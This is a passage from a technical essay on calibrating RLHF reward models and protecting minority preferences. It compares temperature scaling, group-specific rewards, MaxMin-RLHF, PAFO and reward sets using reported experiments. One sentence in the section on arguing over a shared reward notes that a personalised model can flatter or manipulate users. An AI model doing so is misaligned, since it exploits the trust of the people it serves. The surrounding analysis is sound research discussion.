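Chance alone produces a larger ECE in small groups than in large ones, an effect mentioned earlier for MORE's test sets. For a bin with $n$ pairs and true accuracy $a$, the average gap between observed and true accuracy is about $0.8\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The table shows the resulting ECE for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

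| Test pairs | ECE with 5 bins | ECE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Even if the model were perfectly calibrated for both groups, a minority group with 200 test pairs would seem five times worse calibrated than a majority group with 5,000. The third step therefore uses equal numbers of pairs.

The developer can account for the ECE's upward bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. To do this, the developer keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each pair right with a probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on that test set. An observed ECE inside that range is no evidence of miscalibration. Resampling doesn't fix the bias, because every resample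 adds noise and pushes the ECE up further.

### Why several labels per pair help

With one label per pair, a developer can check only averages over many pairs. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for a set of pairs, but the true share is 0.5 for half of them and 0.9 for the rest. The labels average 0.7, so the model looks calibrated although it is wrong by 0.2 on every pair.

Two labels from different members of the same group are enough to detect this. If the model predicts p, the true share is q, and the labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, then

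$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y_1)(p-y_2)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

Averaging the product on the left over all pairs therefore estimates the model's mean squared error. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.04, and an estimate from 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.007.

Collecting more labels for a pair also gives a more precise estimate of how preferences split on it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train language models to judge pairs by predicting what share of a population would prefer each answer. They note that the average of m labels is an unbiased estimate of that share, and that its variance falls as 1/m. For a true share of 0.7, the standard error is 0.46 with one label and 0.14 with ten.

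For training, one label on each of many pairs may work better than several labels on fewer pairs. Using 50,000 labels in total, Li and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and 50,000 pairs with one label each. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error was 0.097 with ten labels per pair and 0.076 with one. They attribute the lower error to the wider range of prompts, but they also used supervised fine-tuning for the ten-label data and reinforcement learning for the single-label data, which could explain some of the difference. The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing random personas, and real people may disagree in different ways. Still, it is probably sensible to collect single labels on many pairs for training and several labels per pair for a smaller test set.

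### Temperature scaling

Before crediting adaptive weights with better calibration, a developer should check how much of the improvement is achievable with temperature scaling alone. The best temperature T is the divisor that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs.

Suppose the model ranks 75% of pairs with a margin of 2 correctly. A margin of 2 means a confidence of 0.88, so the model is overconfident by 0.13. A confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, so T should be 2/1.10, about 1.82. Dividing by 1.82 reduces the log loss on these pairs from 0.627 to 0.562. With 500 pairs, the standard error of that improvement is about 0.017. Every other margin shrinks by the same factor, so a margin of 3 becomes 1.65 and its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.84. No margin changes sign, so the model ranks every pair as before.

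In Li and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of an untuned Gemma-2-9B judge from 0.129 to 0.083, the lowest of any method they tried on this model, while its agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. The best of their own methods had a slightly higher ECE (0.088) but a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122), and it agreed with the majority 87.1% of the time. Choosing between the two by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse judge.

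The comparison suggested earlier, which applies temperature scaling to both MORE and the pooled model, should therefore use log loss on fresh pairs. If MORE still has the lower loss, its scores contain more information about people's choices than the pooled model's scores do.

A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected a language-model judge with two parameters, a scale and a shift, fitted on mathematics answers. The same correction raised the judge's ECE from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks, and also raised it in three other domains. The company's own judge, which they were promoting, improved in all four domains, but its ECE on code was still 0.142. Refitting with 100 labelled code answers reduced that to 0.090. A few hundred held-out pairs from each dataset should therefore be enough to fit separate temperatures.

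### Correcting several groups at once

In the example at the start of this section, the best single temperature for groups C and D is exactly 1, which leaves the model's confidence unchanged. Separate temperatures would calibrate both groups. Dividing C's margins by 0.63 raises the confidence to 0.9, and dividing D's by 1.64 lowers it to 0.7. Using separate temperatures requires knowing which group each pair belongs to, which is easy if the groups are datasets with distinctive prompts and hard if they are people using the same chatbot.

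Giving each group its own temperature can't help when groups prefer opposite answers, as groups A and B did in the earlier example, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, show how much a correction can help and what its limits are. They studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had each rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. They trained a model on the majority ratings, then measured how closely its predictions matched the full distribution of ratings.

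| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on majority ratings | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| With a 12-parameter correction fitted to the splits | 0.144 |
| With training on the splits as well | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.069 |

The best possible score is above zero because five ratings per comment are only a sample of what people think. Temperature scaling closed half the gap to that score, and retraining added very little to the final correction. Fitting the correction to one rating per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five.

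However, the correction did not show which comments people would disagree about. The correlation between the model's confidence and annotators' disagreement was only 0.12 before the correction and 0.14 after it. The improvement came from lowering the model's confidence in all its predictions, as temperature scaling does to a reward model.

The Instagram data doesn't record who the annotators were, so Bisharat and colleagues used a dataset about irony to compare men and women. The two groups called nearly the same share of texts ironic (32.3% and 30.4%), but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of texts. Matching each group's overall rate would therefore be weak evidence that a model could predict either group's judgements of individual texts.

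| Model | Brier score, men | Brier score, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| With correction | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on the split of labels, with correction | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

The correction improved both groups' scores by about 0.07 but did not change the difference between them. (The last difference was calculated from unrounded scores.) The researchers explain that a shared model makes one prediction per item, so it can't adjust in different directions for the two groups. They also acknowledge that women's labels may be harder to predict, because the best possible score can differ between groups. Training a model on each group alone, as in the fourth step of the test, would help to distinguish these explanations.

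One way past the limit is to tell the model which group it is predicting. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, learn a vector for each value group, add it to the model's representation of the text, and give each group g its own temperature $u_g$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid g) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A,g)-r(B,g)}{u_g}\right).$$

The reward here depends on the group, so two groups can rank the same answers differently. To measure calibration, the researchers sort each group's predictions into ten bins and fit a straight line to the observed rates. A perfectly calibrated model gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. On HH-RLHF, a baseline with no group information had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between groups. Their method had an average slope of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and accuracy rose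 from 61% to 64%.

Much of that gain came from the group information. A simpler model, with a separate output for each group and no special treatment of calibration, reached 63% accuracy and a slope of 0.96 ± 0.07. The groups on HH-RLHF were sets of pairs that reflected particular values, not sets of people. The experiment shows that a model can be calibrated for each kind of value if the input specifies which one applies, but a deployed chatbot would need a way to determine this.

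A developer could also keep several reward functions and let them vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that some set of k annotators' reward functions can match the population's preference shares with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). The proof draws k annotators at random. The share of them who prefer A then has a variance of $q(1-q)/k$ around the true share q, which is at most 1/(4k) because $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4. With ten reward functions, the typical error is at most 0.16. The vote could show that a pair is contested, but the developer would still have to decide what the language model should do about it.

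### Does better calibration produce a better language model?

Best-of-n selection, as noted earlier, depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the probability that the selected answer is y:

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = n\,\pi(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)^{\,n-1},$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the share of the language model's answers to prompt x that score lower than y. (The formula assumes that ties are rare and that each answer has a small probability.) With four samples, selection makes an answer at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely as before and a median answer half as likely. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change C, so better calibration of their scale cannot explain MORE's best-of-four win rates.

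In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scale does matter. Dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T, because the optimal policy depends on the rewards only through r/β. With β at 0.5, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds between two answers by 55. Dividing the rewards by 1.82 lowers that factor to 9, and so would raising β to 0.91 with the uncalibrated model. Experiments that compare reward models should therefore try several values of β for each, because a difference at a single β may only show that the penalty suited one model's reward scale better.

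No single β can correct miscalibration that differs between groups. On the pairs from groups C and D, the reward model's margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16 in both groups, while calibrated margins would multiply them by 81 for C and 5.4 for D. If the language model should move further where people agree more, the uncalibrated reward model pushes it too hard on D's prompts and not hard enough on C's. This seems the best argument for calibrating each group, but it fails if the training algorithm rescales rewards for each prompt, as GRPO normally does by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for the sampled answers.

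InfAlign deliberately discards the scale of the rewards. Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 answers to each prompt from the starting model and replace each answer's reward with the share of those samples that score lower. They call this "calibration", but it is unrelated to ECE. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one prompt and 1, 2 and 3 on another become the same three ranks. Prompts on which people barely have a preference therefore get the same range of rewards as prompts on which nearly everyone agrees, and a dataset with large margins can't dominate training.

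Using these ranks as rewards gave higher win rates at a given KL divergence than the alternatives tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and similar results on summaries. Another reward model, about 77% accurate, judged the answers. Win rates measure how often an answer wins, not by how much, so the test suits a method based on ranks. The result is still evidence that a language model can improve without rewards that match how often people choose one answer over another.

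Well-calibrated margins may slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing all rewards by 1.82 cuts the variance by a factor of 3.3 and raises this lower bound by about half. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, though their proof covers only a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every answer.

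Normalising the rewards removes the effect of a uniform change in scale, and Razin and colleagues do this in their experiments. Normalising over the whole dataset does not remove differences between prompts. If a prompt has two equally likely answers and people split 55 to 45, a calibrated reward margin is 0.20 and the reward variance is 0.01. If people split 90 to 10, the variance is 1.21. The language model would learn much more slowly from the first prompt. That may be what the developer wants for contested questions, but it is a drawback if the labels are split only because annotators were careless.

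The most striking evidence for calibration comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a bug. Two of them were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But the first had about a third of the second's ECE, and in reinforcement learning it produced steady improvement while the second made training collapse.

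The first model was also better at telling successes from failures. Its AUC, the probability that a random success scored above a random failure, was 0.095 higher. It also learned from twice as many successes as failures, drawn from several sources, while the second model learned from four times as many failures as successes, all from one source. In another comparison, a language model trained with SWE-RM's rewards alone solved 33.0% of the tasks on a multilingual test, against 21.0% for one trained with a poorly calibrated reward model. That reward model was also less accurate, and was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM.

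Shum and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to blame calibration. They argue that if a reward model is calibrated, so that 70% of attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed and likewise for every other score, then training on its scores gives the same average gradient as training on the true outcomes. This is not true in general. If half of all attempts succeed and the reward model scores every attempt 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but the average gradient is zero because every attempt gets the same score. The claim holds only if each score equals that attempt's chance of success, which requires the reward model to discriminate between attempts as well as be calibrated.

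Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with rewards from two judges. The judges used the same 27-billion-parameter model, prompt and calibration labels, and differed only in how the researchers read a probability from them. The training algorithm did not rescale rewards for each prompt, so calibration could affect training.

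| Reward | ECE during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Company's judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Checking against the correct answer | – | 76.9% |

Halving the ECE came with a gain of 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), based on one training run per reward. The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers slightly better, so even a clear gain would not have been due to calibration alone. In 57% of cases, the language model's eight attempts at a problem were all right or all wrong, so it could learn little from the judges' scores. Calibration may matter more on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on those, the company's judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. The language model scored 74.1% with that judge and 75.3% when trained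 on the correct answers, a difference that was not statistically significant either.

A cleaner test for preference data would make two versions of one reward model, one with a single temperature for all the datasets and one with a separate temperature for each dataset. Both versions would rank the answers to any prompt identically. Training a language model on each version, with several values of β, several random seeds and no rescaling of rewards for each prompt, would measure the effect of per-group calibration by itself.

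## Measuring and limiting the cost to minority preferences

A reward model can become much less accurate for a small group while its average accuracy barely changes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of their preferences. The last column is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the users.

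| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Between the first row and the last, average accuracy rises slightly while accuracy on the minority's choices falls by 28 points. A developer who looked only at the average would think the 10:1 model was as good as the 1:1 model, although it predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

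### What to measure

Evaluation should start with accuracy and log loss for each group, with a separate row for pairs on which the groups disagree, because a group's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on those pairs. Suppose two groups agree on 80% of pairs, and a reward model matches the majority's preference 80% of the time, whether or not the minority agrees. The model is right on 80% of pairs for the majority and 68% for the minority, a gap that could simply reflect noisier labels from the minority. But on the pairs where the groups disagree, the model is right only 20% of the time for the minority.

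To find response pairs on which the groups disagree, the developer can show the same pairs to several members of each group. If the groups have labelled different pairs, a rougher method is to train one reward model per group and pick out the pairs that the models rank in opposite orders.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar pattern in a hate-speech classifier. Three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the classifier learned from the majority label. It was 69% accurate overall, 80% on unanimous posts and 58% on the rest. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because one different vote could usually have changed the "correct" label on a disputed post. Training on the split of votes instead of the majority label made no difference. Giving each annotator a separate output layer lowered accuracy on disputed posts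 to 55%, perhaps because the researchers averaged the outputs, which brings back the majority view.

The remaining measure is the gap between the shared model and one trained only on the group's pairs, as in the calibration test. For a small group, fine-tuning the shared model on those pairs is better than training from scratch.

### What upweighting a minority costs

*PAFO*, posted in June 2026, measured this gap on a benchmark called DSP. Each prompt has five answers, one in each of four styles (business, academic, literary and entertainment) and an ordinary one. The paper simulated 500 users with 20 training pairs each. 60% of users always prefer the academic answer and 25% the business one. The minority is made up of the other three types of user, at 5% each. Each pair sets the user's preferred answer against one of the other four, chosen at random. All the reward models started from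 Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 31.47% | 78.76% | 71.67% |
| Personalised | 69.67% | 78.40% | 77.09% |
| Personalised, minority upweighted | 72.73% | 76.38% | 75.83% |
| Personalised, then trained on the minority alone | 82.73% | 49.41% | 54.41% |
| PAFO | 74.47% | 78.72% | 78.08% |

The plain model's failure follows from the design. Any single score puts the five answers in some order, so the top answer beats the four others, the next beats three, and so on until the last, which beats none. The expected accuracies for the five types of user are therefore 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% in some order, which average 50%. Dataset weights can only change which types get the low accuracies. A model that ranked the styles by popularity would be right on 25% of the minority's pairs, so 31% is about what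 one should expect.

The personalised model also receives a learned vector for the user's ID and some answers the user liked before. This more than doubled minority accuracy and barely reduced majority accuracy. But two other personalised methods, VPL and GPO, scored only 31% and 34% on the minority, so giving a model information about the user does not guarantee that the model learns to use that information.

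Upweighting the minority in the personalised model raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the minority and lowered it by 2.0 for the majority. Because the majority is nearly six times as large, overall accuracy fell. The researchers multiplied the minority's losses by only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which raises its share of the total weight from 15% to at most 19%. Equal weight for the two sides would need a factor of 5.7. They also didn't upweight the minority in the plain model, so the experiment adds little to what the arithmetic above already shows about weights on a single shared score.

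Training further on the minority alone shows how much there was to gain, about 13 points, but it ruins the model for everyone else. PAFO tries to keep some of that gain by distilling two models into one:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everybody. It will mostly fit the majority.
2. Train a copy of it further on the minority's pairs, to make a minority specialist.
3. Start the final model as a copy of the minority specialist.
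4. For each training pair, take the margin from the specialist for that user's group, and train the final model to match it as well as the label.

The loss is

$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\,\sigma(m_S)\big),$$

where $m_T$ is the specialist's margin, $m_S$ is the final model's margin, CE is the cross-entropy and α sets the balance. If the specialist gives a margin of 2 and the final model 0.5, the predicted probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62, and the distillation term widens the margin with a strength of 0.26. The label alone would do so with a strength of 0.38, and would keep pushing after the two models agreed.

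Choosing the right specialist for each pair seems to be what matters. Minority accuracy was 69.60% with distillation from only the majority's model, and 67.40% with more training on the labels instead of distillation. Both are slightly below the ordinary personalised model.

On DSP's 1,500 minority test pairs, PAFO got 72 more right than that model and 26 more than upweighting. On a second benchmark, Personal-LLM, PAFO scored 75.00% on the minority and upweighting 73.33%, a difference of five pairs in 300. So PAFO probably improves on ordinary personalisation, but its advantage over upweighting is mainly that it doesn't reduce accuracy for the majority.

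The researchers start from the same mathematical condition as minimum-norm weighting, but consider it impractical to solve for the weights at every step in a large model. MORE does this with little compute by using only the reward head's gradients, so a comparison with it would have been useful.

At inference, PAFO needs the user's ID and history but no group label. A new user has neither an ID vector nor a history. The first example of an answer the user liked helped much more than the second. Users' types are unusually easy to infer in DSP, because one liked poem identifies a literary user and each type's preferences never change. Real people's preferences are harder to infer. In PRISM and Community Alignment, adding personal terms to a shared reward brought no improvement. PAFO's results therefore show what is possible when tastes are opposed, stable and visible in a user's history.

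### Separate rewards for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a single reward cannot represent groups with different preferences, however much data it has. Because a pooled model settles at the weighted average of the groups' preference rates, with two groups it misses a group with a share η of the labels by 1 − η times the difference between their rates. The paper turns this into a bound on the reward model's parameters:

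$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\phi^*$ are the parameters that fit the pooled labels, $\phi_u^*$ are those that fit group u, and D limits the size of the model's internal features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, 0.6 for groups A and B in the running example. With more groups, ε is how much further group u lies from some reference group than any other group does. A final step shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward scores lower on group u's reward than one trained for that group, by an amount that grows with the square of the error in the reward.

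Despite its name, this impossibility result is fairly modest. It proves that any group that differs from the rest, including the majority, loses something, and that small, unusual groups have the largest guaranteed loss. The size of the loss in practice depends on constants that nobody knows for a real model.

MaxMin-RLHF keeps a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels, retrains each model on its users, and repeats. In the simulations, every user was in the right group after four rounds. Training the language model then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the model to raise that group's reward. This resembles worst-group weighting, except that the groups no longer have to share a score. They still share a language model, so conflicts between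 groups over the same prompt remain.

Comparing scores between groups can mislead, because adding 10 to every score from A's reward model changes none of its predictions but could make B look like the worst-off group throughout training. A developer using this method should at least subtract each reward model's average score on the starting language model's answers from that model's scores, and preferably check that the scores have comparable spreads.

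GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, in three simulated conflicts. By the minority's standards, MaxMin won 56% to 60% of comparisons, while a model trained with a single reward model from a 10:1 mixture won 45% or 46%. However, MaxMin apparently learned from an even mixture. When the single reward model was also trained on an even mixture, MaxMin led by only 8, 2 and 3 points in the three conflicts, and the standard error of one win rate on 50 prompts is about 7 points.

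Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, object that MaxMin does badly when the worst-off group is also rare, which is the situation it is meant for. They repeated MaxMin's experiment on film reviews and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, so a small group gets an unreliable reward, and training that tries to protect the group optimises for the wrong objective.

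Their method puts a shared layer under the groups' separate outputs:

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_u.$$

The vector φ holds the language model's internal features. Everyone's labels help to fit the matrix B, which reduces these features to K traits. Group u's own labels only have to determine the K weights in $w_u$, which are non-negative and sum to one. Policy training then favours the worst-off group, as in MaxMin.

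The table gives the minority's average score on two tasks. In the film reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief solutions, the minority wanted detailed step-by-step ones, and both gave some weight to correctness.

| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
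|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing a layer clearly helped when the minority was 10% of the data or less. At 15% and 20%, plain MaxMin did better on mathematics, presumably because the minority then had enough labels to train its own reward model and sharing a layer only hurt performance. MaxMin also scored worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

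Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an error bound for each group that depends only on the total number of labels. As stated, the bound can't hold for very small groups, because nothing would determine the weights of a group with no labels. The two groups in their tasks also had a trait in common, which the shared layer exploits. I expect the benefit to be smaller for groups with directly opposed preferences.

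### Sets of rewards and predicted disagreement

Other methods try to preserve the disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Training needs several labels per pair, but no annotator identities.

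The method builds the set one reward at a time. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and the first reward ranks A first. The set's share for A is then 100%, which is 30 points too high, so the second reward is trained to rank B first on pairs like this. Refitting the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 removes the error. On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards matched the annotators' votes better than any single reward could if its whole share had to go to one response. This is a weak test, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 70% by itself. The set's advantage over a Bradley–Terry model is that one of its rewards ranks B first, and a developer can train a language model on that reward.

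The members don't have to correspond to real groups. Suppose people split evenly between long and short answers, and evenly between formal and casual ones. On pairs that differ only in length or only in tone, a "long and formal" reward and a "short and casual" reward together match the votes perfectly, even if everyone who prefers long answers prefers them casual. Anonymous votes can't rule out this mismatch because they don't show which votes came from the same person.

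A theorem in the paper also shows that the developer can remove extreme rewards from the set with little damage to calibration. This is useful if those rewards represent vandals, but it can also exclude a minority. Suppose 95% of people always agree and 5% always take the opposite view. The minority's reward then disagrees with the population 19 times as often as the majority's does. Removing it leaves the minority unrepresented but raises the average squared error by only 0.0025.

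The researchers suggest using the set to show several answers, combine them, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Picking at random keeps variety across the population, but a user from a 5% minority would still get that minority's model only 5% of the time. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these.

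Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, keep one reward model but have it predict disagreement as well. An ordinary model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. It gives the same near-zero margin to two answers that everyone finds equally good and to two answers that each delight half the users and annoy the rest. Their model gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, and predicts

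$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preference pairs alone cannot fix these numbers, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The solution is to collect two extra labels on individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. With the bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50% respectively has a mean reward of 1 and a spread of 1. If the first probability falls to 69%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. A developer can then penalise disputed answers by ranking answers on, say, the tenth percentile of their reward instead of the mean.

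With labels from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and preference pairs from the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for an ordinary reward model to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The ordinary model was trained without the judge's labels, which also reflect the judge's knowledge of which answers are good, so the RewardBench gain may not come from modelling disagreement. In best-of-n selection, ranking answers by lower percentiles improved the average score from a separate reward model, but that model represents pooled preferences, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether any minority was better off. Penalising spread should protect a minority from answers it finds offensive, but it won't give that minority the answers it wants.

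### The argument over a shared reward

A shared reward model has strong practical advantages. The developer maintains and tests only one model, new users get the same service as old ones, and every label helps all users. Most people supply too few labels to train a personal model, and a personal model can easily learn noise, such as the inconsistent ratings in PRISM.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that these difficulties are manageable. One system can serve thousands of small per-user additions to a model from a single graphics processor, and a few well-chosen questions can replace a long user history. To handle instability, she recommends separating stable preferences, such as the level of expertise someone wants, from those that change with the situation.

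One objection to a shared reward is that its errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Random errors affect everyone and roughly even out over many conversations, but when the reward favours the majority's preference on every contested pair, the same people lose each time. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Satisfaction surveys may miss this because most respondents are in the majority and the others have never tried a model that suited them.

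This seems right as a criticism of averages, but Gârbacea goes too far in calling personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. On DSP, that was roughly true of one personalised method and false of two others, and gains have been hard to find with real users. Personalisation also carries risks that accuracy doesn't measure. A model that knows a user's preferences can flatter or manipulate the user, reveal private facts, and reinforce existing beliefs. Critics add that a system that behaves differently for each person is hard to audit. Gârbacea proposes letting style, tone and level of detail vary, requiring safeguards for sensitive or value-laden subjects, and keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

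Whether a minority has any claim to influence the reward depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgement, a dissenting label is a failure to follow instructions, and complaints about who is represented are misplaced. If they supply evidence the designers lack, leaving a group out can lose information, such as which phrases its members find insulting, and can wrong the group by treating its testimony as worthless. If they have authority to decide how the model behaves, representation is directly a matter of fairness, and a small group may deserve more influence than its numbers would give it.

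These roles imply different dataset weights. Under the evidence view, a group's weight should depend on what it knows about the question. Under the authority view, population shares are the natural starting point, possibly with a minimum weight for small groups. Minimum-norm weighting follows neither view, because its weights depend on the lengths and directions of gradients.

### When to give up one weighted model

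A reasonable rule is to keep one weighted model as long as some setting of the weights makes its performance on contested pairs acceptably close, for every group, to that of a model trained for that group. How large a gap is acceptable is a question of fairness, and the developer should decide it before seeing the results.

Applying the rule means training the shared model with several fixed weightings, from population shares to equal weights for each group, and plotting each group's accuracy and log loss on contested pairs against the others'. If one setting is good enough for every group, that is the one to use. If a group's gap is no larger than the gap between random halves of the same data, there is nothing to fix. If every improvement for the minority worsens the majority's results by about as much, as it must for any single score on DSP, further tuning will only shift the loss between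 groups.

A minority group should get a separate reward model only if its members give the same answers when asked twice and the subject is one on which the model may treat people differently. Tone is such a subject, so a group that disagrees about tone can have its own reward model. If the disagreement is about whether a medicine is dangerous, developers should keep the shared reward model and look for better evidence.

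What replaces the single score depends on the information available:

| What the developer has | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| User histories at inference | A personalised reward model, with minority accuracy reported separately |
| Group labels in training, plenty of labels for each group | A separate reward model for each group |
| Group labels in training, but one group supplies less than about 10% of the data | Separate outputs on a shared layer |
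| Several anonymous labels per pair | A set of rewards, with several answers shown to the user |
| One anonymous label per pair | The shared model, until better labels are available |

Separate rewards for each group help most if the deployed system can identify which group it is serving or let the user choose one. Otherwise the developer has to choose weights again to combine the rewards into one policy.
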